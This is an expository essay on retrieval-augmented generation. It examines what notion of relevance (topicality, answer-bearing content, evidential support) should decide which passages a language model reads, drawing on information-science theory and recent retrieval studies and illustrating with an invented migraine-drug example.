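# What Notion of Relevance Should Govern the Evidence an AI System Is Shown

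## How a system chooses what a model reads

In information science, relevance is the relation between a piece of information and the question, task or need it serves. The field adopted the notion in the early 1950s, when engineers began to build machines for searching document collections, and people still judge searches by it. For most of that time, a person did the searching and chose from a list of results. Language models now search as well. A model sends a query, receives a small selection of texts and writes an answer from them, and the person who asked often sees little besides the answer. The rule that selects the texts may favour those that are on the right topic, contain an answer, raise the model's score on a test, or come from reliable sources. These criteria can lead to quite different selections.

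The technique is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A model's knowledge stops growing when its training ends, so it has no information about yesterday's news or a client's files. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model tends to invent an answer when it has none, and cannot identify the source passage for an answer it gets right. RAG adds documents to the model's input without changing the model. The practice is spreading. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and found that the share of replies drawing on web search was rising on all four platforms.

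### One question through the pipeline

Suppose someone asks whether a certain drug reduces migraine days, the number of days in a month on which a person has a migraine. (The drug is invented, and so is everything about it below.)

Before anyone asks a question, the builders of the system prepare a corpus, the collection of documents that the system can search. They convert web pages, PDFs and tables into clean text, keep headings, dates and authors as labels, and cut the text into passages of about a paragraph. Tang and colleagues observe that the method that takes the least computation, cutting at a fixed length, splits text in mid-thought. A trial report cut this way may end up with the drug's name in one passage and the finding of no effect in the next. If the builders drop the author and date at this stage, no later step can use them.

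The system then turns the question into a query. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists the usual ways of doing this: rewording the question, splitting it into parts, adding related terms, or having a model write a hypothetical answer and searching for texts that resemble it. The last method works because a document looks more like an answer than like a question, but it also biases the search. A model's guess at the migraine question would probably be that the drug helps, and the search would then favour passages that agree. Tang and colleagues warn more generally that the retriever will match the generated text whether or not the corpus supports it.

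The retriever scores passages against the query, by shared words or closeness of meaning, and returns the highest-scoring ones. It has to be fast because the corpus may hold millions of passages. A slower reranker then compares each returned passage with the query more closely and reorders them. Builders tune the retriever to miss as few relevant passages as possible and the reranker to put the best ones at the top. The pipeline in *A Hybrid Retrieval and Reranking Framework for Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) kept 20 reranked passages for each query and gave the model five. Systems pass on so few partly because of cost, and partly because models use long inputs less well than short ones and tend to overlook what is in the middle.

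Many systems refine the selection of passages before giving it to the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* recommends removing duplicates, covering different aspects of the query and preferring recent or domain-relevant sources. These steps involve judgments about which evidence is better. For example, a preference for recent sources would count against a ten-year-old trial even if no later trial has improved on it. The reader model, which is the language model that writes the answer, then receives the question and the chosen passages. Ideally, its answer includes a citation for each claim.

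A fixed pipeline runs these steps in an order set by its designer, whereas in a search agent the model itself chooses whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. Models differ widely in how often they choose to search. When Amani and colleagues sent the same 1,000 prompts to several models through their APIs, GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. Once an agent does search, it condenses the user's prompt into a short query, reads the results and writes another query. The words of the first query come mostly from the conversation. Later queries take more and more of their words from earlier results and become more specific about dates, places and names, so the first page an agent retrieves can shape all its later searches.

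The search loop does not always make progress. *A Picture of Agentic Search* (2026) traced how agents change their queries within a run and found that they alternated between rewriting a query substantially and repeating an earlier one. They added or removed terms only in the early rounds and began repeating queries from about the third, probably because they had begun to stall. Such loops now run in very large numbers. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026) counted 14.44 million requests in 3.97 million sessions in the logs of a single research-oriented search service, or between three and four searches per session.

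The donated conversations give an idea of how much material reaches an agent, and how little of it the answer acknowledges. These are the averages that Amani and colleagues report:

| Platform | Queries per prompt | Web addresses returned per prompt | Share of returned addresses that the answer cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.1 | 43.2 | 13.3% |
| Claude | 1.8 | 16.6 | 19.9% |
| Grok | 4.6 | 40.7 | 1.8% |
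| DeepSeek | 2.6 | 14.4 | 34.1% |

The addresses also depend on the platform. Reddit and YouTube dominate the results that ChatGPT and Grok receive, but do not appear in Claude's. Two people who ask two different assistants the migraine question may therefore get answers based on quite different sources, without having any say in which sources are used.

### Saracevic's scheme and the choice of property

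All these components estimate relevance. In the general form given by the information scientist Tefko Saracevic (2007), relevance always relates some P to some Q along some property R, and one can also measure the strength of the relation on some scale S. In information science, the Ps are information objects, such as documents or passages, and the Qs are contexts, such as a question, a problem, a task or a state of knowledge. R is the property that connects them, such as topicality or utility, and S may be a plain yes or no or a matter of degree.

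On this account, a passage is relevant only to a question, and only under a specified notion of relevance, R. Let Q be the question whether a drug reduces migraine days, and let P be an encyclopedia entry that describes the drug and migraine but gives no results. P scores very high if R is topicality, the degree to which a passage is about the subject of the query, but zero if R is whether the passage states or implies an answer. Anyone who builds a retriever has to choose R, and the whole dispute about what a model should read is about that choice.

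Even a full description of the searcher's need, Q, leaves R open, though a poor description can also make a search fail. Mizzaro's *How many relevances in information retrieval?* separates four things that a loose description of Q runs together: the real information need, the need as the person perceives it, the request in ordinary language, and the query that goes into the machine. In its example, a student who has to write a paper on artificial intelligence in information filtering mistakes filtering for retrieval and ends up with a query on the wrong subject. Documents that fit the query may then be useless for the need. But a search can return a passage that doesn't help even when all four coincide. Suppose a person wants to know whether the drug reduces migraine days, knows that this is the need, and types exactly that. The encyclopedia entry is still on the topic and still doesn't contain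 the answer.

The same reasoning applies to search agents. An agent that rewrites its query changes Q. *Beyond Relevance* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most such systems leave the retriever unchanged, and that it is often an old, simple one that matches words. The retriever therefore selects passages by the same property, however the agent rewrites the query.

### Subject relevance and user relevance

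The oldest division among the candidates for R comes from two papers B. C. Vickery wrote for a 1958 conference, whose proceedings appeared in 1959. *The Structure of Information Retrieval Systems* explains what makes an item relevant to a subject that somebody looks up. The item may be indexed under that subject or under a broader, narrower or neighbouring one, and how far to go in each direction is "at the discretion of the designer". This relevance to a subject concerns documents and headings, and one can work it out without consulting users.

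The companion paper, *Subject Analysis for Information Retrieval*, argued that "user relevance" should decide how far the designer goes. A searcher who asks about the destruction of bacteria by dyestuffs may turn out to want a document on the destruction of dyestuffs by bacteria. The two subjects are distinct, and an index can keep them apart, but whether it should depends on what searchers do with the results, which designers can learn only by studying searchers.

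Later writers turned this into a sharp opposition. Saracevic credits Vickery with being the first to see that relevance has two manifestations, and Mizzaro puts them at opposite ends of a scale. One end is the relation between a document and a query, judged by topic alone. The other is the relation between the information a person takes in and that person's real need, including their task and circumstances. Vickery's own papers separate the two less sharply, because they treat user relevance as the test of how broadly to draw the limits of the subject. A retrieval system that got those limits right would therefore satisfy both.

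### When the reader is a model

That arrangement needs a user who looks at what the machine returns. Vickery sketched how a machine without close contact with its users might learn from them. It would count the items they reject, find the levels of generality where rejections are concentrated, and stop retrieving at those levels. Decades later, web search engines did much the same on a vast scale, using clicks and the time people spend on a page. In each case, the person who reads the documents also judges them.

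RAG divides the work between the model, which reads the passages, and the person, who assesses the answer. The person may notice that an answer is wrong but can't reject any of the passages, because none were shown to them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that retrieval should therefore aim to improve what the model writes rather than to match the topic. *Retrieval-Enhanced Machine Learning* (Zamani, Diaz and colleagues, 2022) had already proposed counting machine learning models among the users of information access systems.

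It is less obvious whether a model can be a user in Vickery's sense. Saracevic distinguished systems, which "create" relevance by matching a query to documents, from people, who "derive" it by relating what they get to the problem in hand. The distinction was never sharp. Saracevic allowed that people with little knowledge of a subject match words much as a machine does, and that a system might one day be intelligent enough to derive some aspect of relevance, though the same review called "intelligent agent" an oxymoron for the time being. A language model that reads a trial report and works out what it implies for the question has plainly moved some way from creating relevance toward deriving it. But the role of Vickery's user is then split between the model, which reads the documents, and a person who doesn't read them but has the need and bears the consequences of a bad answer.

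A doctor, a hospital or a regulator may also have to decide whether to accept what the system says. Such an overseer needs evidence that can be checked, which a model may well not need.

The person could still look at the sources, but few do. PPC Land's *ai search summaries reduce link clicks for google users* reports Pew's finding that Google users clicked a link inside the AI summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary, against 15% of visits to pages without one. Much of what people look up is trivial, and someone with a medical question may well be more careful than average, so we should not take the 1% as the rate at which people check claims that matter to them.

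A person who opened every link cited in an answer would still miss part of what the answer is based on. Amani and colleagues broke answers into single claims and used language models to test each one against the cited pages and against pages the search returned but the answer didn't cite. In a sample, the models' verdicts matched those of human annotators 93% of the time. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of all claims, depending on the platform and the setting, had support only in uncited pages. A further 15 to 20% or more had no support in anything the search returned.

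### Six passages, three places

In the migraine example, the corpus contains six passages, all invented for illustration, that bear on the question in some way.

- **A** is an encyclopedia entry on the drug and on migraine. It gives no result.
- **B** is the seller's page, which says that the drug halves migraine days.
- **C** reports a large registered trial, one whose researchers filed their plan publicly beforehand. It found no difference between the drug and a placebo, a dummy treatment.
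- **D** is a retraction notice, in which a journal withdraws the small study behind B. The notice names neither the drug nor migraine.
- **E** is a methods paper. It shows that headache trials overstate the benefit of a treatment when they are unblinded, that is, when the patients know what they are getting.
- **F** is a news story that rewrites B.

Suppose the model has room for three passages and the system shows it A, B and F. The two standard measures of how well the system has done are precision, the share of the passages shown that are relevant, and recall, the share of the relevant passages that are shown. If "relevant" means "about the drug and migraine", then A, B, C and F are relevant. All three passages shown are relevant, so precision is three out of three. The system has shown three of the four relevant passages, so recall is three out of four, and most builders would accept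 both scores.

If a passage counts as relevant when it contains an answer, right or wrong, then B, C and F are relevant. The system has shown two of them, so precision and recall are both two out of three. If a passage must instead give a reason to doubt the seller's figure, then C, D and E are relevant, and both measures drop to zero because the system has shown none of them. Across the definitions so far, precision for the same three passages has ranged from perfect to zero.

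Precision and recall date from a 1955 article by Allen Kent, James Perry and colleagues, and one of the two was originally called "relevance". (Saracevic's 2007 review says it was precision, but Saracevic's *Why is relevance still the basic notion in information science?* says it was recall.) Both measure how well the relevance a system computes agrees with the relevance a person judges, with the person's judgment as the standard. Neither measure tests that judgment or specifies which property the person should judge, and different people often judge differently. So when engineers design a retriever for recall and a reranker for precision, they still haven't specified what either should find.

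A good search agent does not remove the need to choose a property, though it has a real advantage over a single search. It could read B, look up the study behind it by title and find D, and it could search for bias in headache trials and find E. Each passage would then be on the topic of the query that fetched it. But the agent has to think of those queries and decide which results to keep, and both depend on some notion of what bears on the question. That notion is now in the model, where it is harder to inspect than in the retriever. Training does not necessarily supply a good one because, as Tang and colleagues note, a reward that depends only on the final answer cannot show which of the searches along the way were useful.

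A longer list would still have a cutoff. Three places may seem too few when ChatGPT collects about 43 web addresses for a prompt, but a real corpus would not contain just one version of each of the six passages. A seller's claim that sounds good may have dozens of rewrites, all on topic and all containing an answer, while the retraction notice exists only once and could still miss the cutoff.

If the model sees B, C and F, all three answer the question, but two give the seller's figure and only one gives the trial's finding. A, B and C provide the seller's claim, the best evidence against it, and some background. C, D and E provide the trial and two reasons to distrust the seller, but they leave out the seller's claim. D also withdraws a study that the other two may not mention, and E matters only if that study was unblinded.

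## Topicality: evidence that is about the question

Most retrievers start from topicality, which librarians call aboutness and have used to organise catalogues for well over a century. Saracevic points out that cataloguers never had to specify how a search should work. They decide what a book is about once, before anybody asks for it. But a retriever has to compare millions of passages with a question its builders have never seen, so it has to measure aboutness as a number.

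### From shared words to embeddings

The simplest measure counts the words that the question and the passage share. This works badly because words such as "reduce" and "days" appear everywhere and indicate little about the subject. *A Statistical Interpretation of Term Specificity and Its Application in Retrieval* (Spärck Jones, 1972) proposed giving more weight to matches on more specific terms. Indexers called a term specific if it stood for a narrow concept, but Spärck Jones treated a term as more specific if fewer documents contained it. This simple change improved results considerably on the test collections.

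A word's weight is usually log(N/n), where N is the number of passages in the corpus and n is the number that contain the word. In a corpus of a million passages, using base-10 logarithms, a drug name found in 100 passages has a weight of 4, "migraine", found in 1,000, has a weight of 3, and "reduce" and "days", each found in 100,000, have a weight of 1. A passage that shares only the drug's name with the question therefore outscores one that shares only "reduce" and "days". Multiplying each weight by the number of times the word occurs in the passage gives tf-idf (term frequency, inverse document frequency). BM25, the best-known descendant of tf-idf and still a common retriever, also limits how much a passage gains by repeating a word and adjusts for the passage's length.

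Word matching misses a passage that discusses the same thing in other words. Dense retrievers deal with this by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that stand for the meaning of a text. A neural network called an encoder produces the lists, and its training moves texts of similar meaning close together. One common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two lists, treated as arrows from the same starting point:

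cos(q, d) = (q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q is the query's embedding and d is the passage's. Their lengths, |q| and |d|, are each the square root of the sum of the squares of the embedding's numbers. The cosine is 1 when the embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Suppose an encoder used only three numbers, for how much a text has to do with headaches, medicines and academic publishing. The migraine question might be (3, 4, 0) and a leaflet on migraine treatments (4, 3, 0). Both have length 5 and the top of the fraction is 12 + 12 + 0 = 24, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. An editorial notice in a medical journal might be (0, 3, 4), which also has length 5. The top of the fraction is then 12, so the cosine is 12/25, or 0.48. Real encoders use hundreds of numbers, few of which have a meaning that a person could name. Many systems use only the top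 of the fraction, called the dot product, which *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024) describes as the most common choice. The dot product ranks passages exactly as the cosine does when all their embeddings have the same length.

For the six invented passages about the migraine drug, let the similarities to the question be as follows:

| Passage | Similarity |
|---|---|
| A, encyclopedia entry | 0.90 |
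| B, seller's page | 0.85 |
| F, news story rewriting B | 0.83 |
| C, large registered trial | 0.80 |
| E, methods paper on headache trials | 0.45 |
| D, retraction notice | 0.20 |

With room for three, the system shows the model A, B and F. The trial misses the cutoff by 0.03.

### Neutral and open to checking

One advantage of choosing passages this way is that a person can judge topicality without knowing the answer. A clerk with no idea whether the drug works can see that A, B, C and F are about the drug and migraine. Topicality also doesn't favour either answer. B reports a large benefit and C reports none, yet their scores differ by only 0.05, and that difference doesn't depend on which is right. A retriever meant to favour true passages would need some prior assumptions about what is true.

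Patrick Wilson, a philosopher who taught librarianship at Berkeley, analysed this kind of neutrality in *Two Kinds of Power* (1968). The book distinguishes two kinds of control, as White (2019) explains in *Patrick Wilson*. Descriptive control is the power to retrieve every text that fits a neutral description, while exploitative control is the power to get the best text for one's purpose. One can tell whether a text fits a neutral description "without any consideration of virtues or vices or utilities".

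Anyone who has the corpus, the encoder and the scoring rule can also check the result by recomputing the scores and seeing whether the system showed the highest ones. Wilson wanted the makers of bibliographies to publish their specifications, including what they had searched, how they had selected from it and what counted as an item. With those specifications, a search that finds nothing can be what Wilson called a negative success, because it establishes that the material searched contains no such text. Without them, the search is inconclusive. For example, if a hospital knows that a system searched a particular register of trials and displayed everything that scored 0.80 or more, and only one trial on a drug appears, it can conclude that no other trial on that drug in the register scored that high.

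Wilson thought that readers want the best text for their purpose, rather than descriptive control. They make do with a neutral list because nobody can reliably supply that text. The list is also less neutral than it looks, because a claim that has been rewritten many times has more chances to appear on it.

### Whether a text has a subject

Topical relevance depends on what a text is about, and Wilson argued that there is often no fact about that. Bibliographers had assigned subjects to millions of works without instructions in any manual for identifying a subject, and Wilson doubted that such instructions could be written. Two descriptions of a text may be equally precise, with no way to decide which one gives its subject, or whether the text has two subjects.

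Wilson examined four methods that a cataloguer might use. To see how they differ, consider the full report of the trial behind C, and suppose that a health insurer paid for it. One method is to look for the author's purpose. The researchers say they want to establish whether insurers should cover the drug, so by this method the report is about reimbursement. But authors often have several purposes, and some misdescribe their own work.

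One can instead look for whatever dominates the text and stands out from the rest. If the report has several vivid pages on patients who left the trial because of dizziness, many readers would file the report under side effects. Others would not, because, as Wilson objected, different things dominate different readers' attention.

Counting references can misidentify a document's topic, although it seems more objective. The most frequent words in a trial report are probably "patients" and "placebo", so counting would group this one with thousands of others. Wilson observed that a history of events in Petrograd might mention the city constantly even though the city was only the setting. A work entirely about someone's political career might never contain the phrase "political career".

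The remaining method is to look for a rule that explains what the text includes and what it leaves out. Everything in the report may bear on the drug's effect on migraine, or it may just as well bear on how to run a headache trial from which many patients drop out. Both rules fit, and Wilson calls choosing between them "a piece of artistry on our part".

The methods have produced at least four subjects for one report, and none of them is wrong. Wilson concluded that the texts filed under a subject need not share any feature that distinguishes them from texts filed elsewhere. Cutting texts into passages does not help, because paragraphs are as hard to assign to a subject as books are. A brief remark or a few figures in a table may also be the most valuable part of a text, even though the text is not about them.

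White thinks the critique fits the classification of whole books best, and that indexing scientific journals with a fixed vocabulary is probably more predictable. Wilson granted that most cases call for no fine distinctions, and nobody would dispute that A is on the topic of the migraine question. E is harder to place because its authors' purpose makes it a paper about trial design, while a count of its words might make it one about headache. No further fact settles whether E is on the topic, so any cutoff the system uses decides this arbitrarily.

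Weighted word overlap effectively counts references mechanically, and it has the same trouble with the phrase that never occurs. Embeddings handle that better, but their scores depend on which texts the encoder was trained to treat as similar, and this similarity may not match any of the four methods. An overseer who recomputes the 0.45 for E has verified the calculation but still doesn't know in what sense, if any, E is 45% about the question.

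### Relevant documents off the topic

Even when everyone agrees on the subject, a document about it may not help the reader, and the document that does help may be about something else. Harter (1992) argued this in *Psychological relevance and information science*, starting from a theory of conversation by Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson. In their theory, a remark is more relevant to a hearer the greater its cognitive effects and the less effort it takes to process. A remark has a cognitive effect when it strengthens or overturns a belief, or when the hearer combines it with existing beliefs to reach a new conclusion. Harter applied the theory to retrieval, treating a document as the remark and a searcher as the hearer.

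The retraction notice, D, is a document of this kind. Suppose a doctor has read B, which cites its supporting study by journal, volume and page. D gives the same volume and page and withdraws the article. It mentions neither the drug nor migraine, so it has the lowest similarity of the six. But B and D together imply that the seller's figure has lost its support, which neither implies alone. A has the highest similarity, but a doctor who already knows what the drug is learns nothing from it. Ranking by cognitive effects would put D far above A.

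Topical search is badly suited to finding D. In a later book, Patrick Wilson noted that texts that would be useful together are hard to find when their topics differ. A citation connects B and D, and a searcher has to know about the study before looking for its retraction.

*Some new tests of relevance theory in information science* (2010) argues that tf-idf is already an objective counterpart of Sperber and Wilson's idea, because both weigh effects against effort in a context. But the context in those tests is a set of terms. D is important because of something the doctor learned from B, and no weighting of the words in the question can supply that.

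Still, cognitive effects could not simply replace topicality. D would have no effect on a reader who had never heard of the study, so a retriever would need information about what each reader believes. A false passage can also have large effects, and the seller's page may well change more minds than the trial. William Cooper had earlier defined relevance by logical consequence, which makes it depend less on the reader's psychology.

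### On the topic, without the answer

An on-topic passage that lacks the answer mostly wastes a human reader's time, but it can lead a language model to answer incorrectly. Cuconasu and colleagues give the example of a question about the colour of Napoleon's horse. A retriever might return a passage on the colour of a horse that belonged to Joséphine, Napoleon's first wife, and the model might report that colour.

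Their experiment used 10,000 real Google queries and a corpus of 21 million Wikipedia passages of 100 words each. For every query they knew one passage that contained the answer. They gave a model this passage, either alone or with others, and varied what the others were. Some were distractors, the passages that a dense retriever scored highest among those without the answer. Others came from the corpus at random. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 2, a small open model from 2023, with the answer-containing passage always placed next to the question:

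| Passages added | Accuracy with distractors | Accuracy with random passages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| 1 | 42.8% | 48.6% |
| 4 | 38.0% | 52.2% |
| 14 | 41.2% | 58.6% |

Adding a single distractor lowered the model's accuracy by almost 14 points. Accuracy was slightly lower still when the distractors came from a retriever trained specifically to tell good passages from near misses, falling to 40.7% with one distractor. Near misses are also common. In a separate test on 2,889 queries, the top-ranked passage contained an accepted answer only 25% of the time with the dense retriever and 30% with BM25.

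The paper became famous for the right-hand column, which suggested that unrelated text can help. In *The Powerless Noise*, Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment and got almost the same figures for Llama 2, including the drop with one distractor, but showed that the benefit of random passages came largely from the set-up. The original instructions limited answers to five tokens (words or pieces of words) and offered a code for "no answer", and the output was cut off after 15 tokens. Many of the errors were truncated answers or needless refusals, which were less frequent when random passages were present. With a proper chat format, more room for the answer and simpler instructions, Llama 2's accuracy on the answer-containing passage alone rose to 81.3%, and adding 14 random passages lowered it to 78.9%. Llama 3's accuracy fell from 87.0% to 85.1%.

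Mazuryk and colleagues tested only random passages under the better conditions, so the 2024 results for distractors remain in some doubt. Part of that 14-point loss may also have come from truncation and refusal. The newer results do establish that text on other subjects does little harm.

Better evidence on distractors comes from Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, who devised a measure for it. They show a model a question q with one irrelevant passage p, and tell it to answer from the passage or else decline. The distracting effect is the probability that the model fails to decline:

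DE(q, p) = 1 − P(the model declines, given q and p)

To ensure the passages were irrelevant, they excluded any that contained the correct answer or that a separate model classified as implying it. They then placed passages with a known distracting effect beside the passage containing the answer and tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 5.4 points when the added passage had an effect below 0.2, and by 5.9 to 11.5 points when the effect was above 0.8. Llama-3.3-70B had the smallest drop in the latter case, from 81.1% to 75.2%.

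Topical ranking makes the problem worse. The higher a retriever ranked an irrelevant passage, the more distracting it was on average, and when a reranker was added, the irrelevant passages near the top were even more distracting. Amiraz and colleagues explain that a passage both systems have wrongly ranked as relevant is likely to mislead the model too. The same passages also tended to distract all seven models, so a builder can't expect to solve the problem by changing the model.

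The distractors they produced on purpose help explain what misleads a model. They had a strong model write four types of passage. Passages that only discussed a related topic, such as the birth date of Abraham Lincoln's son for a question about Lincoln's own, distracted least. Those that gave a wrong answer with a disclaimer distracted most. One such passage described the idea that the song "On the Road Again" first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II* as a popular misconception. Falcon-3-3B, a small model, answered with that film even though the passage beside it contained the correct answer. The researchers also altered a retriever to look for text close to the question but far from the answer, by subtracting the correct answer's embedding from the question's. Its passages distracted less than the ordinary retriever's.

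Passages therefore mislead a model by appearing to answer the question, not merely by being on topic. A topical retriever ranks these passages near the top for the same reasons it ranks the right passage there.

Training can make a model more resistant to distractors. When Amiraz and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 800 questions with highly distracting passages, its accuracy on a deliberately hard test rose from 40.3% to 49.4%, compared with 46.9% after training on ordinary retrieved passages. Size also seems to help, since Llama-3.3-70B lost about half as many points to a strong distractor as the 3-billion-parameter Llama. The newest models in these experiments date from late 2024, and the best current ones may well lose less. But even a model that ignores every distractor can't use a passage that distractors have pushed below the cutoff.

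### Short, early and literal

The scores are a flawed measure of topicality. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025), by Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, tested what raises them, using 250 questions about single facts, such as who published a video game. For each question, they built pairs of documents that differed in one respect and compared the scores.

The retrievers showed four biases. They scored a sentence containing the answer higher when it stood alone than when unrelated text followed it, and higher at the beginning of a document than at the end. They also gave higher scores to text that used the exact form of a name in the query, so a question about "Seyhun" matched a text about "Seyhun" better than the same text about "Houshang Seyhoun". Repeating the name raised the score too. The effect of length probably arises because the encoder compresses a whole passage into one embedding,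 where unrelated sentences dilute the one containing the answer.

Whether the document contained the answer also affected its score, though often less. Retrievers trained on questions paired with suitable passages generally scored the document with the answer higher. Contriever, which had no such training, tended to score it lower. Contriever also supplied the distractors in the Llama 2 experiment.

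Fayyaz and colleagues then combined the biases. One document in each pair repeated the name from the question and added a sentence about it that did not contain the answer. The other had the sentence with the answer between two blocks of unrelated text. Across eight retrievers, the document with the answer scored higher in 0.4% to 8.0% of pairs.

The test deliberately favored the foil. Most of the text around the answer concerned something else, so the foil was more on topic, and even a perfect measure of topicality might have ranked it first. The result is therefore harder to blame on particular retrievers, because a better measure of topicality would not necessarily change it. When the researchers added a false answer to the foil, the retrievers ranked the foil above the true document every time. GPT-4o models that received the false document then did worse than with no document.

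These biases would explain why B ranks above C in the migraine example. A seller's page is short, uses the drug's familiar name in its first line and repeats it. A trial report may use the drug's chemical name and give the result only after describing the patients and the method. So B scores 0.85 and C scores 0.80. F takes most of its wording from B, so the model receives the seller's figure twice, along with an encyclopedia entry that gives no reason to doubt that figure.

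## Answer-bearing evidence

A passage on the colour of Joséphine's horse fails as evidence because it doesn't give the colour of Napoleon's horse. An obvious remedy is to select answer-bearing passages, which state or imply an answer to the question, whether right or wrong. It is usually easy to see what a passage states but harder to determine what it implies. William Cooper, a colleague of Patrick Wilson at Berkeley, proposed an exact test for implication in 1971.

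### Minimal premise sets

Cooper treated a collection of documents as a store of sentences and started with yes-or-no questions. Each question becomes two statements, p and not-p. For "Is hydrogen a halogen?" (halogens are the family of elements that includes chlorine and iodine), p is "Hydrogen is a halogen" and not-p is "Hydrogen is not a halogen". A set of stored sentences entails a statement if the statement must be true whenever all the sentences in the set are. A set that entails p or not-p is a minimal premise set if removing any one sentence breaks the entailment, and a sentence is logically relevant to the question if it belongs to at least one such set.

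Mizzaro (1997), in *Relevance*, puts the definition into symbols. With M for a set of stored sentences and ⊨ for "entails", a sentence s is relevant when there is some M such that:

s ∈ M, and (M ⊨ p or M ⊨ not-p), and M without s no longer entails that statement

A document is relevant if at least one of its sentences is.

Suppose the store contains four sentences:

1. Hydrogen is in group 1 of the periodic table.
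2. Every halogen is in group 17.
3. No element is in two groups.
4. Hydrogen is the lightest element.

Sentences 1, 2 and 3 together entail that hydrogen is not a halogen, and no two of them do, so all three are relevant. Sentence 4 is about hydrogen but contributes nothing to the entailment. Cooper required the set to be minimal because adding sentence 4 to the other three would preserve the entailment. Without this requirement, any sentence would count as relevant once the store entailed an answer.

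The premises may also come from different documents. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) uses the question of when the director of the film *Parasite* was born. One document says that Bong Joon-ho directed the film, a second that Bong was born in 1969, and a third that the film won an award in 2019. The yes-or-no version of the question is whether the director was born in 1969. The first two documents form a minimal premise set, since neither is enough alone. The third belongs to no such set, but a topical retriever might well rank it above the second because it names the film and the second does not.

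Cooper's definition also treats evidence for either answer as equally relevant. If a bad textbook in the store contains the sentence "Hydrogen is a halogen," that sentence is a minimal premise set by itself, and it is as relevant as the three that entail the opposite. A search that followed the definition would return the premises for both answers and leave the reader to decide between them.

Taken literally, the definition fails when the store contradicts itself, as any large corpus does. In classical logic a contradiction entails every statement, so a sentence saying that a certain battle took place in May and another denying it would form a minimal premise set for the claim that hydrogen is a halogen. Requiring every premise set to be consistent solves this problem. The strictness of entailment is a harder problem, because the argument about hydrogen fails without sentence 3, which hardly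 any chemist would bother to write down.

### From entailment to support

The strictness matters more when the evidence is empirical. In the migraine example, passage C reports that a large trial found no difference between the drug and a placebo. This doesn't entail that the drug fails to reduce migraine days, because the trial could have missed an effect by chance. Passage B, the seller's page, states that the drug halves migraine days, which entails that it reduces them. Applied strictly, Cooper's definition would include the seller's page and leave out the trial, because a careful report of a result supports an answer without entailing it. The seller's claim could instead be stored as "The seller says that the drug halves migraine days", but that sentence entails nothing about the drug, and its value as evidence depends on how far to trust the seller.

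Wilson's 1973 paper on "situational relevance" kept part of Cooper's framework but replaced entailment with evidential support. As White explains, information is relevant in this sense if it raises or lowers the degree to which a belief is confirmed. In an example White adapts from the paper, someone believes that a bank account holds at least $150, and then a cheque for $175 bounces. The bounced cheque doesn't entail that the belief is false, because the account might have held $160, but it is relevant because it makes the belief much less likely.

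Wilson also tied relevance to a person's concerns. Someone has a concern when a matter could be one of several ways and they care which way it is. A patient deciding whether to take the drug has a concern about its effect, whereas a person who just enjoys reading about medicines has only an interest. Having a concern implies being ready to act on it, so there are things the patient ought to know. Relevance to a concern is still a matter of logic. The bounced cheque is relevant to the customer's balance even if the customer ignores the bank's alerts, whereas in Harter's account a document must affect the reader's mind to be relevant.

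The idea of support has a simple version in probability theory. Let h be a hypothesis and e a piece of evidence. Then e is relevant to h if and only if

P(h given e) ≠ P(h)

Evidence that raises the probability of h supports h, and evidence that lowers it counts against h. If reading C would lower a doctor's estimate of the probability that the drug works from 50% to 10%, then C is relevant, although it entails neither answer. The definition also allows for degrees of relevance, which Cooper's does not.

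The test is awkward to apply to mixed documents. A review article that describes one good trial in the drug's favour and an equally good one against it might leave the doctor's probability at 50%, and would then count as irrelevant. It makes more sense to apply the test to each trial separately. The probabilities also depend on what the doctor already knows. If k stands for that knowledge, the fuller condition is P(h given e and k) ≠ P(h given k), so the same passage can be relevant to one reader and irrelevant to another.

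### The expected string

Engineers who train and test retrievers need relevance labels for too many passages to work out premise sets or probabilities for each. Question-answering datasets usually include one or more accepted answers with every question, so a program can label a passage relevant if it contains one of those answers as a string of characters. Cuconasu and colleagues used this test to decide which passages were distractors.

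The test gives false positives. If the accepted answer to the question about the director of *Parasite* is "1969", a passage about the first Moon landing would pass the test. It also gives false negatives, because a text can express the same answer in other words. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) met this problem in *Sufficient Context* when they checked models' answers by string matching. The accepted answer to a question about a former owner of the Los Angeles Lakers was "Gerald Hatten Buss", so the check rejected "Jerry Buss". A passage that used only the shorter name would fail the test too.

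The string test works fairly well on ordinary material. Joren and colleagues had people judge whether 115 retrieved contexts were sufficient to answer the accompanying questions, and the test agreed with the human label 81% of the time. Of the contexts it accepted, 13% were insufficient, and it rejected 24% of the sufficient ones. But the test cannot distinguish a sufficient context from an insufficient one when both contain the answer string. Chen and colleagues found 1,796 such pairs in one dataset of questions that require several facts.

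The string test also excludes much of what Cooper's definition counts as relevant. It examines passages one at a time, so the document that names Bong as the director counts as irrelevant. Cooper's definition admits premises for either side, but the string test accepts only the expected answer, so a retriever trained on its labels learns to favour whatever answer the makers of the dataset accepted. If they had taken the seller's figure as correct, the retriever would be trained not to retrieve the trial report.

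The test does not work for yes-or-no questions, since few passages contain the word "yes" and a great many contain "no". Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, excluded such questions from one dataset because the task required a phrase that a model could extract. The same rule would have excluded the question of whether the drug reduces migraine days.

### Sufficient context

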